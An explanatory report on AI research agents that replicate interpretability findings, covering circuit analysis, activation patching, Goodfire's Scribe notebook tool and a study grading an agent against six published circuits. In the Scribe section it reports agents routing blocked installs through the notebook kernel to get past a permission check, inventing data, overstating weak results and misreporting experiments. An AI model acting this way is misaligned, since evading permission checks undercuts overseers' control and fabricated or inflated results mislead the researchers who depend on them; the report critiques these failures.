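# Automated replication of interpretability research: what AI agents can and cannot reliably reproduce

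## Interpretability findings and what it means to replicate one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. A researcher takes a trained model, usually a language model, and works out which parts produce a given behaviour and what each of them does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single analysis has typically taken several people and a good deal of time. Some research groups have therefore begun to give this work to research agents, which are language models that plan experiments, write and run code, interpret the results and report on them. One way to test such an agent is to give it a question that human researchers have already answered and see whether it reaches the same answer. Judging the outcome requires knowing what an answer looks like in this field,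 which experiments support it, and what "replicate" means, since researchers use the word for at least three different things.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models studied are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. For every position it keeps a long list of numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token there. Each layer computes something from these numbers and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but a layer can affect later layers only through what it adds to the stream.

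Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: it weighs the tokens so far (in the field's word, it "attends" to some more than others) and copies a transformed mixture of what it finds into the current position. An MLP layer, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

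$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the initial encoding and the two terms are what layer $k$'s attention heads and MLP added. Most of the methods below depend on this being a sum. A researcher can take out one head's contribution, or swap in a different one, and let the rest of the model run on.

At the end, the model converts the final state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, and the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities.

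### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known finding of this kind concerns GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They measured performance as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the difference averaged 3.56, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

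The proposed explanation is a circuit, a subset of the model's components that together carry out the behaviour. It contains 26 attention heads. The proposed algorithm is simple: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The three main groups of heads correspond to these steps.

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
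- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last word, "to". They pick up the signal from the second "John" and pass it to the name mover heads, whose attention to "John" it lowers.
- Name mover heads also act at the last word. With "John" suppressed, they attend mainly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to into the output.

Other heads make the circuit less tidy. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repetition by a second route. Two "negative" name movers push against the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why (perhaps they lower the model's confidence, which would reduce the training penalty for wrong answers). Eight backup name movers have little effect until researchers disable the regular ones.

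A circuit finding includes a claim about which heads belong to the circuit (localization) and a claim about what each head does (explanation). An agent can get one right and the other wrong. Wang and colleagues located three name mover heads by their effect on the logits, then tested whether they copy names. They fed each head the internal state at a name token and checked whether that name was among the head's five strongest output tokens. The name appeared there in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

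IOI is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it again because the right answer is a single token and the prompts vary along controlled dimensions, and reported that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of its prompts right. This is compatible with the 99.3%, which counts only how often the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name. Someone who compared the headline figures without checking how each study scored a success would wrongly conclude that a replication had failed.

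### Changing the inside of a model

A head that attends to "Mary" may still have no effect on the answer. To settle that, researchers use causal interventions: they change an internal activation (the numbers that a component produces on a given input) and measure what happens to the output. The main technique is activation patching, for which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, wrote a practical guide. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Take the sentence about Mary and John as the clean prompt. For the corrupted prompt, let Mary do the giving: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now the right answer is "John". With invented numbers, the experiment goes like this:

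1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 3.0.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. The difference is −1.0, so the model now prefers "John".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the output saved in step 1. The difference is 2.0.

Between the corrupted and the clean run lies a gap of 4.0, and the patch closed 3.0 of it:

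$$\frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3.0}{4.0} = 75\%$$

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) calls the numerator the patching effect. Dividing it by the full gap gives the share of the behaviour restored. Repeating the third step for all 144 heads shows which ones matter for this prompt.

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as here, is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Suppose that noising the same head lowers the difference only from 3.0 to 2.5. This is consistent with the denoising result, because a backup head may have taken over, so that either head is sufficient and neither is necessary. When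 two heads are both required, restoring only one achieves nothing, but corrupting either breaks the behaviour. An agent that runs only one of the two tests can therefore miss components of a circuit even if its code is correct.

The choice of corrupted prompt also matters, because patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping the giver, as above, locates the components that track which name is the indirect object and where it appears. It misses components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as those that detect that a name should come next.

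The choice of measure matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability, so they trust the logit difference most. But the logit difference can also mislead. A patch that only damages the model tends to even out its logits, which moves the difference towards zero, and in the example above zero counts as 25% of the behaviour restored. They advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

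Path patching is a finer version of activation patching, in which only chosen later components receive the changed activation and the rest of the model receives the original. Wang and colleagues developed it for the IOI circuit and used it to work backwards from the logits to the name movers, then to the heads that influence them, and so on.

Ablation, a cruder method, removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with one from a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the behavior being studied, since later layers may rely on the component's average output. Mean ablation substitutes that average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names to keep the grammar while removing the information about which name occurs twice.

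They also used it to test their own circuit, which is now the answer that other people's agents are marked against. When they mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance, a measure they call faithfulness. Knocking out all the name movers in the full model reduced performance by only 5%, which is how they discovered the backups. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets where the discrepancy reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit was therefore missing something that the model uses for the task. They did not study the MLP layers in any detail, although the model cannot do the task once all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The explanation did gain some support by predicting a failure.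 If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors, and in such sentences it preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

### Reading activations, features and steering

Other methods start by reading a model's state. The logit lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and converts it into token scores as if it were the final state. Applied layer by layer to the IOI sentence, it would show roughly where "Mary" begins to outrank "John". It takes little compute, and agents use it often. Barez and colleagues warn that it gives only correlational evidence, because the model may not go on to use a token that can be read from a layer. Intermediate layers may also store information in a format that the final conversion misreads.

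Circuits built from heads and MLPs don't show what the activations represent. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break a model's activations into parts. The SAE turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list as closely as it can. Each entry corresponds to a direction in activation space, which researchers call a feature if it seems to represent a concept. A person or a language model names the feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

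The matching intervention is steering, in which researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text and look for a change in the output. If steering with a supposed "refusal" feature makes the model refuse harmless requests, the label has some causal support, though Barez and colleagues caution that finding one direction that works does not rule out others that represent the same thing.

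SAEs add another difficulty for replication. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can recover substantially different features, so a feature described in a paper may not exist in a newly trained SAE. A feature can also fail to fire on text that fits its label. For example, they describe a "starts with S" feature that does not fire on the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its role. Published SAEs, such as the Gemma Scope collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, let a second team work with the same features as the first.

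### Three ways to repeat a study

Take the IOI paper and three tasks that one might set an agent.

In the first, the agent downloads and runs the code that Wang and colleagues released and checks that it gets 3.56 and 87%. This is **reproduction**, which means rerunning the original code on the original data to get the reported numbers. Success shows that the numbers come from that code, but it is weak evidence that the code does what the paper describes, because any mistake in the original is reproduced too. Reproduction tests an agent's persistence in installing software more than its scientific judgement.

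In the second task, the agent gets the paper without the code. It must write its own sentences and its own mean ablation, then test whether the 26 heads still account for most of the behaviour. This is **replication**, which means re-implementing a study from its description and testing whether the finding holds. Success is evidence for the finding, because the result no longer depends on one team's implementation. It also shows that the description was complete enough to work from. Failure is harder to interpret, because the finding may be fragile or the agent may have patched the wrong position. Success can also mislead, because the agent knows the expected result and can keep adjusting its implementation until it gets it.

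For the third, the agent receives only GPT-2 small and some sentences, and has to explain how the model picks the name. **Re-derivation** is reaching a published conclusion through one's own experiments without being told it. This comes closest to testing whether the agent could do original research, and finding the same circuit independently also strengthens the case for the circuit. However, the agent's result may not be independent, because accounts of the IOI circuit have been public since 2022 and a language model could remember the answer from its training data.

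The boundaries between these tasks are not sharp. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) created a range of tasks between the first two by giving agents a paper without its numerical results and its code with some functions missing. The more functions they removed, the closer the task came to replication from scratch. They counted a result as the same if its relative difference from the original was at most 5%. Re-derivation also comes in degrees. Haklay and colleagues told their agent which heads and MLPs belonged to each circuit and asked only what those components do, so the agent had to re-derive the explanation but not the localization.

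Researchers also disagree on terminology. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared definitions from six contexts and found them incompatible. It also noted that the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computer science, had swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability in 2020 to match other sciences. Recent work on interpretability agents is also inconsistent. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) count an independent "replication" run as one part of "reproducibility", but they also use "replication" for tasks in which the agent receives the hypothesis of an established paper and designs its own experiments. Haklay and colleagues describe a task as replicating experts' findings, but it is a partial re-derivation in the terms above. The rest of this report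 uses the three terms as defined above, whatever the original authors call the task.

### What a research agent does, and why this field suits it

A research agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and limits. The agent drafts a plan, writes code for an experiment, runs it and reads the output, which at first is often an error message. It then revises the code or the hypothesis and repeats these steps until it decides to stop and write a report. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built had four tools: the logit lens, activation patching, a viewer for attention patterns and a function that lists token positions. In each round it analysed the latest results and proposed three to five hypotheses and the experiments to run next. Kim and colleagues gave their agent more general tools for editing files and running commands, and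 capped each run at 50 steps, 30 minutes and one dollar of model use.

Agents often need to revise their code before it runs. In Kim and colleagues' tests, with models from 2024 and early 2025, the agents' first attempt crashed 69% of the time. In 29% of runs the agent fixed the crashing code so that it ran, and in 19% the fixed code was also correct. About a third of the fixed code was therefore still incorrect, so running without errors is not enough to show that the experiment was right.

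The outputs of a replication also vary. Bai and colleagues ask for the plan, the code with its data, a walkthrough of the code and a report, so a reader can compare what the agent meant to do with what it did.

Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago and one of Bai's co-authors, has made the case that interpretability is unusually well suited to such agents. In a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), he called it a "dream problem" for them. Most of the experiments run entirely on a computer and need only a model and some computing power, so an agent never has to wait for a laboratory. Many of the claims are causally testable: if somebody says that a head moves names, one can ablate the head and look. And the toolkits already exist. Bai and colleagues add that the field's methods follow fairly standard patterns, which makes it easier to see where an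 experiment went wrong. (Tan's own view is that reviewing the agents' work, and no longer getting them to run experiments, has become the bottleneck.)

An agent can get feedback from experiments quickly and cheaply, which is a real advantage over most sciences, but few interpretability findings have an answer key to check against. Haklay and colleagues point out that explanations often lack a clear ground truth, and that two equally valid ones may differ in framing or level of abstraction. A causal test can rule out a bad explanation and still leave several others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) demonstrated this in a setting where every candidate explanation could be listed. Several circuits reproduced the model's behaviour with zero error, a single circuit had more than one valid interpretation, and several algorithms matched the network's computation perfectly under causal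 tests.

In a milder case from the IOI paper, Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that left out the backup and negative name movers, and found the two about equally faithful. The smaller circuit was less complete under random knockouts, but the harshest search for missing parts found equally large gaps in both. An agent that found the smaller circuit would score lower against the published list of 26 heads, but faithfulness alone would not show that it had done worse.

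## Goodfire's Scribe, an experimenter agent in a working laboratory

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes how the interpretability company used agents in its own research for several months. Goodfire built the tool it describes, picked the examples and ran no controlled comparison, so the post is best read as a practitioner's report. It is still useful because it covers everyday research and describes what went wrong in some detail.

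Goodfire distinguishes developer agents, which build or fix software, from experimenter agents, which run an experiment and draw a conclusion from it. Most agents available in 2025 were developer agents. The company gives three reasons: there is far more training data on writing software than on running good experiments, more customers want software, and the benchmarks that developers compete on mostly measure software tasks. Goodfire's experimenter agent is code-named Scribe.

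### A notebook that stays open

Scribe gives an agent a Jupyter notebook, a document made up of cells of code with each cell's output displayed beneath it. Behind the document runs a process called the kernel, which keeps everything in memory from one cell to the next. Goodfire released a basic version for anyone to use. According to its documentation, Goodfire's *Scribe*, one command starts both a notebook server and an ordinary command-line agent (Anthropic's Claude Code by default, or OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI). A session then runs like this:

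1. The agent opens a session and names it, and Scribe creates a notebook with that name and the current time.
2. The agent sends a piece of code to Scribe, which passes it to the kernel.
3. The kernel runs the code and returns text, an error message or an image. Scribe writes the code and the output into the notebook.
4. The agent reads the output and decides what to run next.

The usual alternative is for the agent to write a whole script and run it from the top, which works badly when the script must first load a large model. Suppose loading takes four minutes and each experiment takes 20 seconds. Thirty experiments run as separate scripts would take 130 minutes, including 120 minutes of loading. In a notebook, the model would load only once, and the whole series would take 14 minutes. Agents' first attempts often crash, and a notebook also makes recovery faster because the agent can fix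 and rerun only the failed cell.

Interpretability benefits more from this than many kinds of programming do. Researchers typically run many small experiments on one unchanged model, such as ablating a head, plotting an attention pattern, or trying the same patch at the next layer. They use each result to decide what to try next. Much of the evidence is also visual, and the agent receives the plots along with the text.

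The notebook also leaves a record that a person can check. It keeps code, results and notes in one file, so a reviewer can see which code produced which figure. Goodfire found that agents working with scripts were reluctant to edit existing files and instead created many near-duplicates with names like "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py". A clear record matters for replication because an agent's written report can be wrong about its own experiments. Tan gives the example of agents that claim to have run ablations when the code shows otherwise. Bai and colleagues later used Scribe in their evaluation of agents' replications.

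However, a notebook can contain results that its current code didn't produce. Suppose an agent computes an average activation, uses it in several experiments, and then changes the cell that computed it. The earlier results still depend on the old average, which no longer appears anywhere in the notebook. marimo, which makes a competing notebook, claims that over 75% of the Jupyter notebooks on GitHub fail to run from top to bottom and that 96% do not reproduce. The company has an interest in those figures, but the problem is real. The remedy is to restart the kernel and rerun the finished notebook from the first cell.

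The notebook also creates a security risk. Command-line agents normally ask permission before running certain commands, but code sent to the notebook's kernel bypasses that check. Goodfire saw agents try to install software through the command line, hit a permission block, and then run the same installation through the notebook.

The released version of Scribe does not come with computing power. The language model behind the agent runs on its provider's servers under the user's existing account, while the model under study runs wherever the researcher has set up the notebook kernel, so anyone who wants to study a large model must first find the hardware. Goodfire later turned its internal research agents into a paid product, Silico. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* (2026), a podcast interview, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam explained that Silico customers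 can connect their own cluster at no extra charge or rent processors with the same credits that pay for the agent. The subscription launched at $1,000 a month, which he expected to cover five to ten autonomous experiments a week.

Goodfire calls notebook access its biggest single lesson and writes that agents are "far more effective" with it. The argument about loading time makes this plausible, at least for speed. To find out whether notebooks also help agents reach more correct conclusions, Goodfire would need to run the same language model on the same tasks with the same budget, with and without the notebook, and it reports no such test.

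### Finding a ribosomal RNA feature again

The example most relevant to replication comes from genomics. Evo 2 is trained on DNA sequences much as a language model is trained on text. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, had trained a sparse autoencoder on Evo 2's activations and described several of its features in a preprint. One, feature 2812, is active on stretches of DNA that encode ribosomal RNA (rRNA), a main component of the machinery cells use to build proteins.

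Goodfire gave an early version of Scribe example code for loading and using Evo 2, the SAE, and the *E. coli* genome, and asked it to "find interesting SAE features" related to known biological concepts. The company wanted to see how the agent would break down such an open-ended request and how long it would keep working. The agent returned several features and a detailed figure. One row showed feature 2812 firing on regions that contain rRNA, which surprised the researchers because nobody had asked for that feature.

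This is a re-derivation as defined earlier, but of only one step. People had already chosen the model, trained the SAE, picked a well-studied genome and written working code. The agent still had to run the genome through Evo 2, read off the SAE's features and look for ones whose activity matches something biologists recognise. That takes judgement, because the SAE has many thousands of features (another published one is number 19746) and an agent that picked a few at random would almost certainly miss this one. It also takes knowledge of biology, which Goodfire counts among the advantages of agents. A machine-learning specialist might see nothing special if Evo 2 behaves differently at the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, but a language model will readily identify them as the three stop codons, which mark the end of a gene's protein-coding part.

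The exact match depends on the supplied SAE. An agent that had to train its own might have found no counterpart to feature 2812. The result is therefore some evidence that the agent can search a given set of features, but it barely tests whether an independent analysis of Evo 2 would find the feature.

The agent may also have remembered the feature from the preprint, perhaps even by its number. Goodfire does not name the language model behind this run or report any check for recall. If the plotted activations are real, the feature does fire on rRNA regions in *E. coli*, whether or not the agent remembered it. Recall would only undercut the claim that the agent discovered this.

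Goodfire does not give the numbers needed to judge how impressive the hit is. The agent proposed several features, and the company compares one of them with the preprint. The agent was good at this task if the others were also sound, but if they were spurious, a researcher without the preprint would have had no easy way to pick out the good one. Goodfire also does not say how many of the preprint's other features the agent missed. The published figure shows a correlation, with no ablation or steering to test whether Evo 2 uses the feature.

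A single genome is weak evidence even for the correlation. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages (viral DNA that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome), includes an independent test of Evo 2 feature 19746, which the original study had linked to prophages across bacteria and their relatives. The feature fired cleanly on prophages in some genomes, but in others it produced background noise or fired in unrelated places. As a prophage detector, it scored 0.636 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, somewhat below the 0.680 of a classifier built on Evo 2. The label was therefore partly right, and testing it on one favourable genome would have made it look more accurate than it was. This doesn't show that the rRNA feature is equally inconsistent, but a plot from *E. coli* alone cannot rule that out.

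### Other tasks taken from published work

Goodfire describes three more runs. The one closest to a replication used Flux, a model that generates images. The researchers gave the agent a minimal description of a method, inspired by a published paper, that takes the difference between the model's activations for smiling and frowning faces and adds it to the activations for new images. The agent ran the method and produced a poster of the results. Goodfire counts the run as a success based on those images, without measuring how reliably the expressions changed or what else changed with them. The run still shows an agent turning a short description of steering into working code.

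In another run, the agent looked for the sets of neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi, to learn how redundantly the model stores them. In the third run, it identified a direction in a vision model's weights that researchers could use to remove unwanted memorization. Goodfire calls this result surprisingly useful, but there was no published answer to compare it with, and Goodfire gives no score for either run.

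The company also built a set of tasks from several interpretability papers, covering circuit discovery, the search for "universal" neurons (which recur across separately trained models) and the analysis of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. This could have been the most informative part of the project, because the papers supply answers to compare with, but Goodfire released the tasks without publishing any results on them. It cautions that they are not formal benchmarks, that nobody has audited them rigorously, and that agents sometimes do badly for mundane reasons such as not following the required output format. The public evidence that Scribe can recover known findings therefore consists of one feature and one loosely specified steering experiment.

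### Where the agents went wrong

A developer agent can run a test suite and keep working until the tests pass, but an experimenter agent has no comparable way to check that a result is correct or to know when to stop trying and accept that there is no effect. Goodfire found that its agents leaned towards optimism when faced with this uncertainty, and describes three forms of that optimism.

The first is shortcutting. An agent that could not fix a bug or download a dataset would sometimes make up data to have something to deliver. In Goodfire's example, the agent decides to draw the log-linear trend one would expect because it cannot get the dataset. This is especially dangerous in a replication. The expected trend is in the paper, so invented data will agree with the original finding, and anyone who compares only the final figures will record a success.

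Goodfire's second category is p-hacking, a term from statistics for trying or selecting analyses until something looks significant. Here it covers putting a good face on a negative result. One agent described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) with recall (the share of true cases flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

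How good an F1 score of 0.5 is depends on how common the positive cases are. If half of all cases are positive, a rule that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.5 is worse than flagging everything without any analysis. If only one case in a hundred is positive, the same rule scores about 0.02, and 0.5 would be a considerable achievement. Readers learn almost nothing from the score unless the agent also reports this baseline. Goodfire also mentions write-ups that emphasised the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result.

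In the third form, which the company calls "eureka"-ing, an agent mistakes a bug for a breakthrough. For example, it gets 100% accuracy because of an error and reports the result as a finding. An experienced researcher would suspect that the answers had leaked into the inputs.

Goodfire does not say how often any of this happened. It expected many of these behaviours to fade as language models improved, and the models it names, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. But Balsam said in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution that even with Claude Fable, a much newer model, an agent can do brilliant work on a coding problem and still miss a detail that invalidates the result.

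### Critics, parallel runs and human review

Goodfire's main remedy is a second language model that acts as a critic. It can review a finished experiment for errors and weak methods, or watch a session as it runs and intervene when the agent starts taking shortcuts. A researcher can also discuss an ongoing session separately with a critic, preferably one from a different developer. In one case Goodfire presents, GPT-5 read a session transcript and spotted an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. This shows that a critic can catch such errors, but Goodfire did not measure how many errors critics miss or how often they object to sound work.

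The company also recommends setting several agents on the same open question. They tend to try different approaches, and in Goodfire's view the effort pays off if just one of them comes across something useful. If all of them agree, it counts the agreement as replication. Both claims need qualifying. Suppose that each of ten agents has a 5% chance of reporting an effect that isn't there. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

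$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

so a lone positive result from a large batch needs a fresh test before anyone believes it. If the errors are not independent, agreement is worth less than it seems. Ten agents that share a language model and the same example code can all repeat one mistake, or all remember the same paper.

Goodfire regards human review as the main limit on how much work its agents can usefully do. It considers a backlog of unreviewed experiments less harmful than a backlog in software, where a team can become dependent on code that nobody understands. It argues that an unreviewed experiment does not stop anyone from getting on with related work. This holds as long as nobody builds on the experiment. But Goodfire also notes that researchers often launch a batch of follow-up experiments right after a successful first one, and it finds agents good at proposing them. If the first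 result came from a bug, the whole batch inherits it, so the first result needs to be checked before the follow-ups start.

People also have to give the agents context that isn't in any file. Much of what a researcher knows about a project, such as which ideas have already failed, is in chat threads and colleagues' heads, and Goodfire's agents had no good long-term memory to accumulate it. So Goodfire's staff spent more of their time planning, writing down their reasoning and reviewing output.

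Goodfire has since built loops of several agents into Silico to catch some of these failures. The product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises an agent that plans and runs experiments and learns over time, but includes no measurements. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam described a large qualitative gap between a day or two of Silico's autonomous research and the same time with a general-purpose agent, and said he hoped to make the comparison more quantitative.

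A public project, *AutoInterp Agent Framework*, automates more of the process, including the choice of question. It draws three papers from a graph of 563 interpretability publications, has an agent read them and propose research questions, and picks one. Agents then run the analysis, make the figures and write a report, all in about two hours. By default, the analysis stops after six rounds or once confidence reaches 85%. That confidence is a language model's estimate of whether the question has been answered, a judgment on which Goodfire found its agents too optimistic. A separate reviewing agent then accepts the report, rejects it or asks for revisions. The developers describe the software as being in "very early stages", and its documentation reports no results.

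## Re-deriving six published circuit analyses

Goodfire released interpretability tasks with known answers but no results on them, while Haklay and colleagues published both. They used six published circuit analyses and gave the list of components in each circuit to a research agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, which had to work out what each component does. The agent's scores looked competitive with the human analyses. The researchers explained why they do not trust those scores, and most of their reasons apply to any test that grades an agent against published findings.

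### The six tasks

In each of the six studies, human researchers had sorted a circuit's components into functional groups, such as the name movers in the IOI circuit. These groups and their descriptions served as the answer key.

| Task | What the model has to do | Model | Components | Groups | Share in largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the recipient | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
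| IOI | Name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than | Continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | Finish "CE" for "Chief Executive Officer" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Colored Objects | Give the colour of one of several objects described earlier | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
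| Entity Tracking | Say what is in one of several boxes described earlier | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

The first IOI list has 18 heads instead of 26 because it leaves out the eight backup name movers.

The last column, calculated from the published groups, shows how well a system could do without any analysis. If it described every head in the Entity Tracking circuit as fetching the object from the right box, it would match the key for 40 of the 64 heads. Greater-Than is even easier because its two groups are the attention heads, which find the starting year, and the MLPs, which favour later years. Anyone who knows that heads move information and MLPs transform it could guess that answer.

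### How the agent worked

The agent studied one component at a time. It started with 20 prompts, the token position where the component acts, and logit-lens and attention results for ten of the prompts. Unlike Goodfire's Scribe, it could not write its own code. It requested calls to its four tools, and a separate program ran them and returned the results. Its instructions required patching experiments. It kept revising its hypotheses until it considered one proven, which took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

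One of its runs concerned head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9). In the starting results, the head attended from the final "to" mainly to the person who was not giving anything, and promoted that person's name. The agent proposed five explanations, ranging from a rule about giving to a preference for words early in the sentence. It then wrote new prompts with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), the names in the opposite order, and three people. It concluded that the head finds the person who has not acted and promotes that person's name, but does not do this for companies. It also reported that replacing the head's output lowers the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16.

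Wang and colleagues classed head 9.9 as a name mover, so the agent got the main point, but two parts of its account are doubtful. It claimed that the head itself identifies the recipient. In the published circuit, the S-inhibition heads do that by steering the name mover's attention, which an agent that studies one head at a time could easily miss. The agent also concluded that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of a name, because patching did not transfer specific names. Its own logit-lens results and Wang and colleagues' copying test both suggest that the head does carry name identity. Patching may have failed to show this because the tool reports changes in probability, and a name that is absent from the prompt starts so close to zero that even a large boost to its logit barely shows.

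After the agent had described every component, Claude grouped the descriptions separately for each token position, without running further experiments. The researchers ran the component analysis three times per task and the grouping five times per analysis, which gave 15 groupings per task to average over.

### Three accuracy scores

GPT-5, the LLM judge, read the agent's explanation and picked the published description that fitted it best. Because the judge chooses from a short list, a vague or partly wrong explanation can earn full credit. For example, the account of head 9.9 only has to resemble "name mover" more than it resembles the five alternatives.

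Haklay and colleagues computed three scores. Suppose the key for a five-head circuit lists heads 1, 2 and 3 as moving names and heads 4 and 5 as detecting duplicates. The agent groups heads 1 and 2 as movers and heads 3, 4 and 5 as detectors.

- Component functionality accuracy uses the descriptions of single components, before any grouping. It is the share that the judge matches to the right published group.
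- Cluster functionality accuracy uses the descriptions of the groups. The agent's label is right for two of two heads in one group and two of three in the other, and the average over the groups is 83%.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that as many heads as possible agree, here four of five, or 80%. The score would still be 80% if the agent had described both groups wrongly.

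The researchers chart the scores for each task and describe them as relatively high but usually short of a perfect match.

### A baseline that runs no experiments of its own

To test whether designing experiments helps, the researchers built a one-shot baseline. Claude Opus 4.1 received ready-made tool outputs for ten prompts, including results from patching with counterfactual prompts drawn at random from the task's dataset. It wrote its description in a single pass and could not follow up on the results. Across the six tasks, the baseline did about as well as the agent.

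The agent may have learned little from its extra experiments. An attention pattern and a logit-lens readout may be enough to identify a name mover, and the agent had both before its first experiment. Or it may have learned things that the scores don't measure. For example, the published description doesn't mention that head 9.9 responds differently to companies, so discovering this doesn't raise the agent's score. Haklay and colleagues regard the ability to test and revise hypotheses as a key advantage of the agent, and they print examples of sensible experiments, but they have no measurement showing that its descriptions are more accurate than the baseline's. Since a system that designs no experiments gets a similar replication score on these tasks, a high score on them is not evidence that a system can do research.

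Studies disagree about whether experiments help agents explain SAE features. The agent in *Automating interpretability with agents* could test hypotheses and steer the model, but it only matched the scores of Delphi, an EleutherAI tool that prompts a language model to explain a feature from some texts on which it is active. Human experts scored lower than both, which raises doubts about what the scores measure. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, agents that refined their explanations through experiments achieved 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods. Those features were difficult to interpret, and experiments probably help more when the explanation isn't clear from a first look.

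### Doubtful entries in the answer key

Some of the agent's apparent errors may be errors in the answer key. An earlier study had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which copies information from each token to the next. The agent's experiments did not show this consistently. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In a long passage, a head with no such preference would have a far lower percentage, so the label has some basis, but it does not fit more than half of the cases. The check is also not quite fair to the original study, which labelled the head for its part in the IOI task, not for its behaviour on general text. With 14 heads in the key, this label accounts for seven percentage points of the component score.

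The Entity Tracking key has larger problems. It lists 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the output. The researchers tested all 40 on 500 examples:

- For 28 of the heads, the right object received the most attention in fewer than half of the examples. For head 14.13 the figure was 2%.
- For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first in more than half of the examples.
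- Replacing a head's output with one from another prompt seldom raised the probability of the right object (in at most 18% of examples for any head). This result does fit the label.

Head 24.5 attended most to the right object in 17% of examples. In a prompt with seven boxes, like one the researchers print, choosing an object at random would be right 14% of the time. The label "value fetcher" may still be true of the 40 heads taken together, because their outputs add up. But an agent could lose a point for describing head 24.5 accurately, while a system that called every head a value fetcher would gain one.

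### How far a circuit depends on the researchers' choices

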